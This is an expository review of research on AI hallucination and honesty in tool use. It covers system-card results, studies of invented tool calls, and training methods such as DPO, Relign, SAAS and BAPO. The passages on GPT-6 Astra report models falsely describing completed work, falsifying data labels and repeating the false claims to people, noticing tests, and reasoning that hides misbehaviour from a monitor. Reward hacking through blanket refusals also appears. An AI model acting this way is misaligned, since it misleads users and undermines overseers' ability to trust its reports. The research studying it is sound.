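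*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes Anthropic's test of how models handle questions with false premises, such as asking the toolmaker's agent why sales fell in a year when they rose. Mythos Preview handled such questions honestly 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these figures can't be compared with those in its earlier system cards. They can't be compared with OpenAI's broken-tool results either, because spotting a false assumption in a question is a different skill from admitting that a search failed.

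On a multilingual test of factual knowledge, Mythos Preview answered wrongly 12.1% of the time, the lowest rate among the models compared, and answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time. If the test has no other category, it answered correctly about 33% of the time.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the factual accuracy of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, using ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged an error. OpenAI measured how often each model's new answer contained any factual error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did better than Sol on both measures, especially when the models had little time to reason.

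A test built from old models' mistakes tends to favour a new model. If two models are equally accurate but make mistakes on different questions, the second will look much better on a set consisting only of the first model's mistakes. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. The comparison may also exaggerate Astra's advantage if many of the flagged answers came from Sol or similar models.

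Two other tests measure false accounts of work. In the first, OpenAI gave the models coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty and counted final reports that misrepresented completed actions, access to tools, checks or work still running in the background. Sol did this four times as often as Astra. In the second test, the task would normally require a search, but the search tool was unavailable. Sol failed to mention this in its final answer ten times as often as Astra. Both ratios are for the highest reasoning setting, and the models ran without the instructions that OpenAI's products include to prevent such behaviour.

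A tenfold reduction could be a fall from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%, and the difference would matter to a user. The ratio also can't be combined with GPT-5's 11% on broken browsing tools. The GPT-5 test counted deceptive answers, whereas the Astra test counts any answer that doesn't mention the missing search, even if what it states is true. OpenAI has since revised some of the alignment tests and added new Astra results in an appendix, so even figures within this card may come from different versions of a test.

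A simulation of ordinary work gives a better idea of how often problems occur than tests designed to provoke dishonesty. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model redo the last turn, while another language model imitated the tools. A monitor then checked for 11 kinds of misbehaviour and rated their severity. It flagged 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's for low-severity misbehaviour, which includes overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success. Astra's rate is 30% lower, a much smaller difference than on the tests designed to provoke dishonesty. The 13.6% suggests that minor problems remain fairly common, though it isn't a rate of false reports because the flags also cover other misbehaviour.

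Apollo Research found a much larger difference in a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. In some follow-up conversations about runs with falsified labels, Astra repeated the false claims to a person or withheld a correction.

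Apollo doesn't regard the low rate as substantial evidence about Astra's honesty, partly because it had only three days to test the model and partly because Astra often recognised that it was in a test. A model that reports its work honestly when it suspects a test may behave differently with a real customer. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being in a test in its reasoning in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, it did so in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

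The chain of thought has also become a less reliable way to detect fabricated work. OpenAI's monitor judged the coding simulation by reading each model's reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. The number of flags could therefore have fallen partly because the monitor missed problems. Confessions might help, because in OpenAI's early experiments they still worked when the model answered without a chain of thought.

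## Reasoning training and invented tools

Transluce suspected that OpenAI's training had encouraged o3 to invent work, but it couldn't change that training to test this. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on open models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason through tasks using tools, and measured how often it tried to use tools it didn't have. The rate rose as the model got better at the tasks. The only fix that lowered the rate by much also removed about half of the model's new skill.

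Yin and colleagues conclude that current methods face a fundamental trade-off between reliability and capability. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a similar loss after training on mathematics, but reversed it in most of their models by adding a small share of unanswerable problems.

### A test with the right tool missing

Yin and colleagues' benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, starts from 296 tools in a safety benchmark for agents. For each tool, a version of ChatGPT wrote a request that only this tool could fulfil. The model then receives the request in two settings, and lacks the necessary tool in both:

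- In the no-tool setting, the system prompt contains only a line calling the model a helpful assistant.
- In the distractor setting, the prompt offers one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

The honest response is always to admit that the tool is missing. DeepSeek-R1 judges the answers and fails any that call the missing tool, claim that it exists, or make up a substitute. It also fails any direct answer, because the information could only have come from the tool. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that fail.

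In one no-tool request, the user asked for the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant. Qwen2.5 7B, the model Yin and colleagues started from, claimed to have looked it up and gave "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". In a distractor request, the user wanted to change a project's end date, but the only tool available adjusted vehicle routes. One trained model called that tool anyway, with the project's code, TL_001, as the route name.

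The rate counts all failures equally. When a user asked to transfer $500 between two accounts, one model wrote out the code for the call and added that this would transfer the money. The judge failed that answer just as it failed the made-up address. In practice, an agent that calls a missing tool would normally get an error message and could still tell the user what had happened. The benchmark covers only a single step, so it doesn't show whether an agent would recover or go on to invent a result.

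The wording of the requests also matters, because the paper's no-tool examples name the missing function, as in "Please use the get_restaurant_address tool". This implies that the tool exists, so a model that goes along with the request may be deferring to the user as much as inventing something. A manager asking the toolmaker's agent for a sales figure would rarely name a function that isn't installed. The distractor requests are closer to ordinary use because they only describe the task, but their system prompt contains long instructions for calling functions and no mention of declining.

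### Tool tasks, school mathematics and thinking modes

In the first experiment, Yin and colleagues repeated ReCall, an existing training method in which the model reasons in text, calls tools, reads the results and continues until it has an answer. It is then trained with GRPO, using a reward based only on the outcome. Every training task came with the tools needed to solve it. As training went on, the model's reward on similar tasks rose, and so did its hallucination rate. By the end, the rate had risen from 34.8% to 90.2% on requests with no tool and from 54.7% to 100% on requests with a distractor.

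That model might have learned that a suitable tool is always available. Yin and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with no tools at all. Its math accuracy improved, but its hallucination rate on the tool benchmark rose again in both settings. They infer that training a model to reason confidently is itself the cause, because it teaches the model to fill gaps with plausible content.

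Every GSM8K problem has a number as its answer, so a response that declines always earns zero. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) argues instead that the model learned from this never to decline, and that the habit carried over to requests for tools. Ravikumar doesn't report a new experiment, and the GSM8K result fits both explanations.

Yin and colleagues then compared the hallucination rates of existing models with and without reasoning, shown in the table. One reasoning model was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that it was trained on that stronger model's answers. Qwen3 8B and 32B have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. The last four pairs, added in the revised paper, are separately trained versions of the same model family.

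| Models compared | No tool, without reasoning | No tool, with reasoning | Distractor, without reasoning | Distractor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B and R1 distillation | 34.8% | 74.3% | 54.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking off and on | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking off and on | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, two versions | 3.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% | 32.1% |
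| Qwen3 235B, two versions | 3.7% | 6.1% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 10.8% | 17.6% | 33.8% | 42.6% |
| Kimi K2, two versions | 1.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 21.3% |

The rate rises in all 14 comparisons, which would be very unlikely by chance. The size of the effect is much less certain. Only four comparisons use the same model with thinking on and off, and three of those differences are small. For Qwen3 8B with no tool, the rise from 4.1% to 5.4% is four more failures out of 296. The exception is the same model with a distractor, which failed about 61 more requests with thinking on. The models in the other pairs differ in more than their reasoning training, so those comparisons can't isolate its effect.

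The choice of model often mattered more than reasoning did. With a distractor, both versions of Kimi K2 failed less often than every other model in the table, and the thinking version did no better than the one without thinking.

*ToolSearcher* (2026), which trains models to find the right tools in a large collection, tested three Qwen models with thinking on and off. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of chosen tools that were right with the share of right tools that the model chose. Thinking lowered all three scores, in the worst case from 0.46 to 0.27. This agrees with the distractor results, though the test measures how well models choose among real tools, not whether they invent them.

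In *HalluWorld* (2026), thinking lowered Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% when the model could read the answer directly from its context, but raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% when the model had to work out what would happen next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. A longer chain of reasoning may give a model more chances to make up intermediate steps.

Reasoning models can also leave available tools unused. According to *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), Qwen3 thinking models with access to tools made almost no tool calls in 400 runs and worked the problems out in text instead. A model that did this on SimpleToolHalluBench would fail for answering directly, even if it never invented a tool. A higher failure rate for a thinking model therefore doesn't show that thinking makes it call tools too readily.

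### Training with and without a reasoning step

The strongest evidence that reasoning plays a part comes from an experiment in which Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on the tool tasks again, this time without having it reason before acting. The table also includes their two attempts to fix the problem. The reward is the average on held-out tool tasks.

| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | Reward on tool tasks | Hallucination rate, no tool |
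|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 34.8% |
| Trained without a reasoning step | 0.28 | 41.4% |
| Trained with a reasoning step | 0.45 | 90.2% |
| Trained with reasoning, then given a warning in the prompt | 0.44 | 87.5% |
| Trained with reasoning, then trained with DPO | 0.34 | 55.8% |

Training added 55 points to the hallucination rate with the reasoning step and about 7 points without it. However, the model also learned much less about the tasks when it didn't reason, and its reward rose by 0.06 instead of 0.23. The reasoning text might lead the model to invent tools, or reasoning might just make the training more effective, so that the model moves further from its original behaviour. Telling these apart would require comparing the two runs at the same reward, for instance by stopping the reasoning run when it reached 0.28.

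In *The Reasoning Trap*'s ablation, the run with reasoning gained about four times as much reward as the run without it, but added more than eight times as much hallucination. This is inconsistent with the abstract, which describes the rise in hallucination as proportional to the gain in performance.

Leaving out the reasoning step may not remove all the reasoning, either. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studied models trained with their thinking mode switched off. Much of the models' improvement came from thinking behaviour that reappeared anyway. Qwen2.5 7B has no such mode, but if something similar happened in the ablation, the comparison would understate the effect of reasoning.

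### A warning and a preference method

Yin and colleagues first tried telling the model, in the system prompt, not to use any tools that the prompt didn't explicitly provide. When the model had no tools, the hallucination rate fell by less than three percentage points. When it had a distractor tool, the rate fell from 100% to 98.9%. They conclude that the behaviour is too ingrained for a prompt to correct.

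They tested only this one warning, though, and it is poorly suited to the distractor setting. A model that calls the route tool to change a project's end date is using a tool the prompt provided, so it obeys the warning and still fails. The warning also gives the model no alternative. An instruction to report a missing tool would have been a fairer test.

The second repair was DPO, which was meant to teach honesty and prevent needless refusals. When the necessary tool was missing, the preferred answer admitted it and the rejected answer made up the tool and its output. When the tool was available, the preferred answer used it correctly and the rejected answer declined.

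DPO cut the hallucination rate to 55.8% with no tool and 71.4% with a distractor, but it also lowered the reward from 0.45 to 0.34. It reversed about 62% of the increase in hallucination from reasoning training and 48% of the increase in reward. After DPO, the model was still better at tool tasks than the original model, but it also still hallucinated more in both settings.

This is a fairly poor trade-off. Linear interpolation between the two trained models in the ablation gives a hallucination rate of about 59% at a reward of 0.34. DPO did only slightly better, so its result is close to a compromise between the two models. The fall in reward also doesn't show what went wrong. The model might have declined tasks it could do, despite the pairs meant to prevent this, or it might have become worse at choosing and combining tools.

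### Changes inside the model

To look for a cause, Yin and colleagues compared the model's internal activations before and after the mathematics training, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. Similarity stayed above 0.9 in every layer for mathematics questions but dropped below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for tool requests. They describe this drop as a collapse of the representations that reliable tool use depends on.

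This is a correlation. To show that the shift causes hallucination, the researchers would have to reverse it in some layers and see whether the model stopped inventing tools. The scores in an appendix to the revised paper also don't suggest that a larger shift goes with more hallucination. After training on tool tasks, similarity fell about equally for tool tasks and mathematics, to between 0.86 and 0.88 in the first layers, yet this was the model that hallucinated on 90% of requests with no tool. The appendix used different tool inputs, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

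In a second analysis, Yin and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations in each part of the model to tell correct answers from hallucinated ones. Scores were highest, above 0.14, in the late layers of the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. These scores can't be accuracies, although the paper's formula defines them that way, because always guessing the more common of two classes gives an accuracy of at least 0.5. If 0.14 means accuracy above chance, the activations distinguish correct answers from hallucinated ones only weakly.

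A classifier can also succeed by detecting something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) give a different reason to doubt the idea of a collapse in *Honesty Is a Race*. They trained a model on logic puzzles until it bluffed nearly every time, and a classifier fitted before the training could still read the right answer from its activations. The training had left that model's knowledge intact but changed how the model used it.

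### How mathematics training removes refusals

Song and colleagues studied the same side effect without tools. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition problems with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, and tested them on unanswerable questions. Each question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. The other models refused between 0% and 1% after training.

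To repair this, Song and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini make ordinary problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a fact or making it vague. In one problem, consecutive whole numbers are written on a blackboard and one is erased. The problem gives the average of the rest and asks which number was erased. The original states that the numbers start at 1, which makes 7 the only answer. With that detail deleted, a model after ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Its arithmetic was correct, since both 7 and 37 fit the edited problem, but nothing in the problem supported its assumption.

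They replaced 10% of the training problems with problems like this and changed the reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{right answer to a solvable problem} \\ 1 & \text{"I don't know" to an unanswerable problem} \\ 0 & \text{anything else} \end{cases}$$

The table compares ordinary training with training on the 10% mixture. Each accuracy figure is an average of the paper's results on five mathematics tests.

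| Model | Refused, unanswerable word problems | Refused, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

The three larger models lost two to four points of accuracy, while their refusal rates rose by about 70 points or more. The largest accuracy losses, of up to ten points, were on a test with only 40 problems, so the averages may overstate the decline. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct also refused far more often after this training than before any reinforcement learning, when its refusal rate was 30%, so the mixture did more than preserve the original rate.

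The result helps decide between the two explanations of the GSM8K experiment. Both versions of each model reasoned before answering and trained on mostly the same mathematics, but training rewarded refusals in only one of them. Ravikumar's explanation therefore accounts for most of the lost refusals in mathematics, although it may not account for everything Yin and colleagues saw with tools.

The smallest model barely changed at a 10% share, and refused about 90% of the time only once the share reached 30%. It almost never refused before training, so training probably had few refusals to reinforce. Larger shares lowered accuracy more. At 50%, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

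The reward itself explains why. Suppose a model thinks that a problem is unanswerable with probability u, and that it would get the problem right with probability p if there is an answer. Declining earns u on average, and answering earns (1 − u)p. Declining is therefore better whenever

$$\frac{u}{1-u} > p$$

If half of the training problems are unanswerable, a model that can't tell which ones has u = 0.5. The left side is then 1, so the model does best by declining everything. If 10% are unanswerable, the left side is 0.11, so such a model should decline only the problems it has less than an 11% chance of solving. How much accuracy a model loses depends on how well it can recognise unanswerable problems and how many it expects.

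This reward also trains a different behavior from TruthRL's. If a model is sure that a problem has an answer but can't work it out, guessing still has a higher expected reward than declining. Song and colleagues suggest that their models learned the limits of their own knowledge, but the reward only requires a model to recognize that a question is defective.

The 99% refusal rate on factual questions also needs caution. The factual test contained only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located, and every test of answerable questions was mathematical, so a model that had learned to refuse all factual questions would have scored very well. The training data also contained errors. When two of the researchers checked a sample, about 13% of o3-mini's edits had failed to produce a sound unanswerable problem, so training sometimes rewarded a model for declining a problem it could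 have solved.

Wang and colleagues, whose training also included unanswerable mathematics, provide some independent support. Their Qwen3 4B reached at least 79% on both the same factual test and Song and colleagues' own problems. But their separate experiment with instructions showed that such refusals can disappear when the prompt no longer asks for them.

Larger models also refuse less after reasoning training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models, of 32 and 70 billion parameters, with the models they were trained from. After the reasoning training, abstention on unanswerable questions was 24% lower on average, even in mathematics and science. *AbstentionBench* also tested the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The final stage, reinforcement learning on answers that software can check,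 reduced abstention.

In some cases, doubt appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally recognise that a problem has no solution, yet fail to abstain. This is encouraging for training, because a model that already detects the flaw only has to learn to report it.

### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

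The experiments with tools don't establish a fundamental trade-off. Yin and colleagues trained one model with 7 billion parameters and tried one preference method on it, after the reasoning training had finished. In TruthRL's experiments, DPO also did much worse than online training at reducing errors without losing right answers. A more direct fix, following Song and colleagues, would be to remove the necessary tool from some training tasks and reward the model for admitting that the tool is missing. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking partly in this way, and the results are some evidence that this can work, although OpenAI changed many other things at the same time. Researchers have since designed rewards for such decisions about tools.

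A simpler option is to add a KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to its original behaviour, but this can also limit how much its reasoning improves. *CARE-RFT* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested the penalty on a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning without the penalty raised the model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 41% to 61%, but lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from about 49% to 35%. With the penalty, its TruthfulQA score was 48%, but its mathematics accuracy rose only half as much, to 51%.

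Li and colleagues blame the shape of the penalty. The usual version grows without limit as training raises the probability of words that were very unlikely under the original model, including words that begin a useful new line of reasoning. Their alternative caps the penalty on such increases. They report that it matched the mathematics gains of unpenalised training while restoring the original model's factual accuracy and calibration. If this also holds for tools, at least part of the trade-off comes from the choice of penalty. A standard penalty is not enough by itself, since the version of ReCall that produced the 90% hallucination rate already included one.

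Bottman and Oblomkov show more generally that the same algorithm can produce an honest model or a bluffing one, depending on what the reward pays. In one of their tasks, a model has to judge whether a program is correct. It earns b points for answering "correct", which no test can prove. It earns r points for answering "buggy", but only if it supplies an input on which the program fails. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always pays. If the model finds a working input with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average. Their simplest prediction is therefore that honesty survives when

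$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

They tested this in seven conditions, mostly with logic puzzles and code, and no run above the threshold ended in constant bluffing. Before training, one code model supplied a working input in 73.5% of its attempts, so the reward for an honest success had to be about 1.36 times the reward for a bluff. ReCall's tool tasks were at the opposite extreme, because they gave no reward for admitting that a tool was missing.

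Increasing the reward for honesty helps only up to a point. When the ratio was 3, the two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. At a ratio of 2, they judged correct programs about as well as before training. Within some range of ratios, these models stayed honest without a large increase in false alarms, but a developer would have to measure how often the model succeeds to find that range.

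## Training agents when to call a tool, ask or decline

Yin and colleagues' agent never trained without the right tools. *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called Relign, which adds two actions that let an agent put off a tool call. The agent can ask the user for missing information or switch to a different tool, and it learns to prefer these actions to a call that can't work.

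### Asking the user or changing tools

Xu and colleagues identify four types of tool hallucination. Suppose the toolmaker's agent has a `sales_lookup` tool that needs a year and a region, and the manager asks for last year's sales without naming a region.

- In a type hallucination, the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, or an irrelevant one such as a translator.
- In a timing hallucination, it repeats a call that it has already made, with the same inputs and the same result.
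- In a format hallucination, it leaves out the region or misspells the name of an input.
- In a content hallucination, it makes up an input, for example by entering "Bavaria" when the manager never mentioned a region.

This measure counts misspelt inputs, which are usually mistakes rather than fabrications. It also gives a task with no tool calls a hallucination rate of zero, even if the agent makes up the answer.

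The training data come from 10,000 tasks in ToolBench, a collection built around real web services. Xu and colleagues left 4,000 tasks unchanged, replaced the tools in 3,000 with unsuitable ones, and removed a necessary detail from the other 3,000. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to switch tools when the ones provided were unsuitable and to ask the user when a detail was missing.

The model then worked through the tasks, and GPT-4o sorted its sampled actions into correct calls, hallucinated calls and the two new actions. DPO trained the model to prefer a correct call to a new action, and either of those to a hallucinated call. Without the first preference, the agent could avoid bad calls by asking the manager about everything.

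The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which had already been trained on ordinary tool tasks. The reliable pass rate is the share of tasks passed minus the share in which a hallucinated call affected the outcome.

| Version | Hallucinated calls | Reliable pass rate | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool training | 50.8% | 65.3% | 2.2 |
| With DPO only | 46.1% | 66.3% | 2.3 |
| With SFT only | 23.4% | 69.6% | 1.7 |
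| With SFT, then DPO (Relign) | 14.6% | 77.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 8.3% | 74.8% | 1.4 |

Relign also cut the hallucination rate by about two-thirds in two other small models and raised their reliable pass rates by seven to eight points. DPO achieved little without SFT, perhaps because a model that hasn't learned to ask questions rarely produces one that can serve as the preferred response in DPO training.

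When Xu and colleagues increased the number of ordinary tool-task training examples from 1,000 to 5,000, the reliable pass rate rose, but hallucination stayed level or rose slightly. They suggest that the data contained too few tasks that an agent can't complete. Ravikumar gives a similar explanation for why mathematics training removes refusals. Xu and colleagues used SFT, with no reward involved.

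### What the pass rate includes

Xu and colleagues made 610 of the 958 test tasks unsolvable by altering them in the same two ways as the training tasks. Only about 36% are solvable, so a pass rate of 77% must include credit for handling unsolvable tasks well. Xu and colleagues report that Relign also improved results on the solvable tasks, but the averages in the table mainly reflect the unsolvable ones.

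The reliable pass rate also deducts for hallucinated results, so it rises when hallucination falls. Five points of Llama's 12-point gain came from its ordinary pass rate, which rose from 82.6% to 87.7%, and the other seven came from a smaller deduction. GPT-4o both labelled the training pairs and graded the test, so some of the gain may reflect its preferences, although its judgments were 92.7% accurate in a human check.

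The results on APIBench, a set of tool tasks not used in Relign's training, are better evidence that the model kept its skill. *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* reports that hallucination fell in all six comparisons, by about three to five points, and tool-call accuracy rose by one to three points. The changes are small, but accuracy should have fallen if Relign had simply made the model reluctant to use tools.

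### When a search is worth its cost

An agent that already has a suitable tool faces a different decision, because it may know the answer without using it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and declining earns 0, as in TruthRL. The agent's remembered sales figure is right with probability p, a search finds the true figure with probability s, and searching costs c points. If the search fails, the agent can still guess or decline. The expected scores are

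$$V_{\text{memory}} = 2p-1 \qquad V_{\text{search}} = s + (1-s)\max(0,\,2p-1) - c \qquad V_{\text{decline}} = 0$$

When p is above one half, searching beats answering from memory if

$$c < 2s(1-p)$$

The right-hand side is the chance that the search corrects a wrong answer, multiplied by the two points gained. The table assumes that a search succeeds 90% of the time.

| Option | Agent is 95% sure | Agent is 60% sure |
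|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Search once, at a cost of 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Search three times, at 0.3 each | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty for searching is small, the agent should answer from memory when it is 95% sure and search when it is 60% sure. But if the penalty is 0.3 per search and the figure takes three searches to find, the agent does best by answering from memory in both cases. When it is 60% sure, it would then give the board a false figure 40% of the time, even though it could have found the true one.

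Many search agents train on a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This halves the limit on c to s(1 − p), so guessing with a 60% chance of being right is better than making three searches with a penalty of 0.15 each.

To decide well, an agent also needs some idea of p, and models seem to have one. In *Search2Skill* (2026), four Qwen3 models chose to search 27 to 36 percentage points more often on the science questions they went on to get wrong than on those they got right.

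### Charging for every search

Developers have a good reason to penalize searches. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent by rewarding only correct answers. By training step 50, it searched on almost every question, including ones it could have answered from memory. Later, about half of its searches came after it had already found enough evidence.

Tang and colleagues then added a fixed penalty for searching. The agent searched much less, but it was less accurate than without the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. They conclude that the agent had stopped making searches it needed. The right amount of searching also changed during training, because the share of questions the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

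*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss with OTC-PO, an earlier method whose reward favours fewer tool calls. On questions that need several facts, OTC-PO cut the calls made by Qwen3 4B from 3.16 to 2.06 per question, but accuracy fell from 45.4% to 41.3%. On single-fact questions, it cut calls from 1.41 to 1.02 and accuracy hardly changed. This pattern is expected from the arithmetic above, because a penalty that is small for one search can add up to more than the benefit of several.

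Tang and colleagues' own method, SAAS, applies the charge selectively. For each question, the agent makes some attempts with search and some without, and the results determine the charge:

- If enough attempts succeed without search, every search costs points.
- If attempts succeed only with search, the agent pays only for searches beyond the fewest that any successful attempt used.
- If the results are unclear, searching is free.

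SAAS applies its search penalty only to fully correct answers, and only after accuracy has stopped improving. An agent therefore can't raise its score by replacing a necessary search with a guess. On seven sets of questions, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained with SAAS averaged 48.7% accuracy with 0.97 searches per question. The most accurate alternative reached 49.8% but used 2.19 searches. With a 3-billion-parameter model, SAAS was the most accurate method and searched the least.

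### Trying each question with and without tools

Chen, Zong and colleagues' own method, AKBE (Agentic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement), makes the same kind of comparison without changing the reward. During training, the model attempts each question several times with search and several times without. AKBE sorts the questions by which of these conditions produced at least one right answer, then trains the model to imitate a suitable attempt, alongside the usual GRPO update.

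| With search | Without search | Category | What the model imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Tool-dependent | The right attempt with the fewest searches |
| Right | Right | Efficiency | A right attempt without search |
| Wrong | Right | Hallucination | A right attempt without search |
| Wrong | Wrong | Both wrong | Nothing |

The first category teaches the model to use a tool efficiently when it needs one, and the second teaches it not to call one when it doesn't. The third covers questions that the model always got wrong when it searched, for example because the results were misleading. AKBE calls this category "hallucination", though the term doesn't refer here to an invented tool or a made-up result. The fourth gives the model no example to follow, so only the ordinary reward applies.

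Compared with standard training, AKBE raised the accuracy of Qwen3 4B by an average of 1.85 points across seven sets of questions and reduced tool calls by 18%. The largest gain, 4.8 points, was on Bamboogle, a small set. The average gain across the other six sets is about 1.4 points.

The tool-dependent examples were the most important. When Chen, Zong and colleagues removed them, every remaining example showed the model answering without search. The model then made even fewer calls, but its accuracy on questions needing several facts fell to 43.6%, below the 45.4% of standard training. Removing the hallucination category lowered accuracy by only about 0.3 points.

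AKBE uses a lenient test for what a model knows, requiring only one correct answer in eight attempts from memory. A model with a 10% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would pass 57% of the time. AKBE would then train it to imitate the lucky attempt, which could teach it to guess. Requiring several correct answers, as SAAS can, makes this less likely.

The reward for the final answer requires an exact match, so it gives no credit for admitting that a search failed. AKBE is evidence that an agent can use tools less without becoming less accurate. It provides little evidence about fabrication, because the experiments didn't measure fabrication separately from other wrong answers.

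### What search does to abstention

Access to search can also make a model more likely to give a false answer when there is nothing to find. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, about half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. Access to search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% on average, but lowered the rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.

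Much of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3 3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from about 53% to 50%. So the harm is modest for most models, and all of them become much more accurate.

The search results made a much bigger difference. Models correctly abstained at least 89% of the time when the search found only documents indicating that the question had no answer, but less than 20% of the time when it found only documents that seemed to support an answer. Documents indicating that there was no answer made up 13% to 22% of the results for unanswerable questions, since people mostly write about what they know. An agent that finds nothing may therefore conclude that it needs to search again.

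Telling six of the models to consider abstaining raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. This instruction gave the models an alternative, unlike Yin and colleagues' warning about missing tools, which was ineffective.

### Learning to say "I don't know" after a search

Training a model to search can make it decline much less often. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5 7B with a version that other researchers had trained to search by rewarding correct answers. Both were told to say so if they could not answer. On 80 questions, the original model declined 15 times, gave 33 right answers and gave 32 wrong ones. The trained version declined three times, gave 41 right answers and gave 36 wrong ones.

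BAPO (Boundary-Aware Policy Optimization) gives "I don't know" half a point, but only if none of the sampled attempts at the question was right. It mostly switches off this bonus early in training so that the agent first learns to search. The bonus takes full effect once accuracy stops improving, except on questions where the agent still gives many different answers.

The table compares BAPO with simpler rewards for Qwen2.5 3B. Results are per 100 questions, averaged over four datasets whose questions require combining several facts. The number of wrong answers is calculated from the paper's figures.

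| Reward | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 45.1 | 54.9 | 0 |
| BAPO | 44.8 | 38.4 | 16.8 |
| BAPO's bonus, always switched on | 37.8 | 27.0 | 35.2 |
| Half a point for every "I don't know" | 30.6 | 16.3 | 53.1 |

Compared with the ordinary reward, BAPO produced 16.5 fewer wrong answers and 0.3 fewer right ones per 100 questions. Almost any user would accept that. Bigger models lost more right answers, about 1 per 100 at 7 billion parameters and 2.6 at 14 billion.

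Liu, Yin and colleagues treat the last two rows as reward hacking, in which the agent declines hard questions instead of working on them. BAPO ranks first on their measure of reliability, but the last row scores highest on right answers minus wrong ones, with 14.3 to BAPO's 6.4. This is expected, because giving half a point for every abstention is essentially TruthRL's ternary reward on a different scale. The more cautious agent is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 0.64 times as much harm as a right one does good.

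The better argument for BAPO's schedule is that a search agent can raise its chance of success by learning to write better queries, whereas a chatbot answering from memory either knows a fact or doesn't. If the agent learns to decline before it learns to search well, it may never discover that it could have found the answer.

BAPO still declines some questions too early. The ordinary search agent correctly answered about 23% of the questions that the 7-billion-parameter BAPO agent declined. The agents searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018 and could make at most three tool calls. On the live web, an agent may find it harder to tell whether an answer is missing or its query was poor.

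### Making one invented tool cancel the reward

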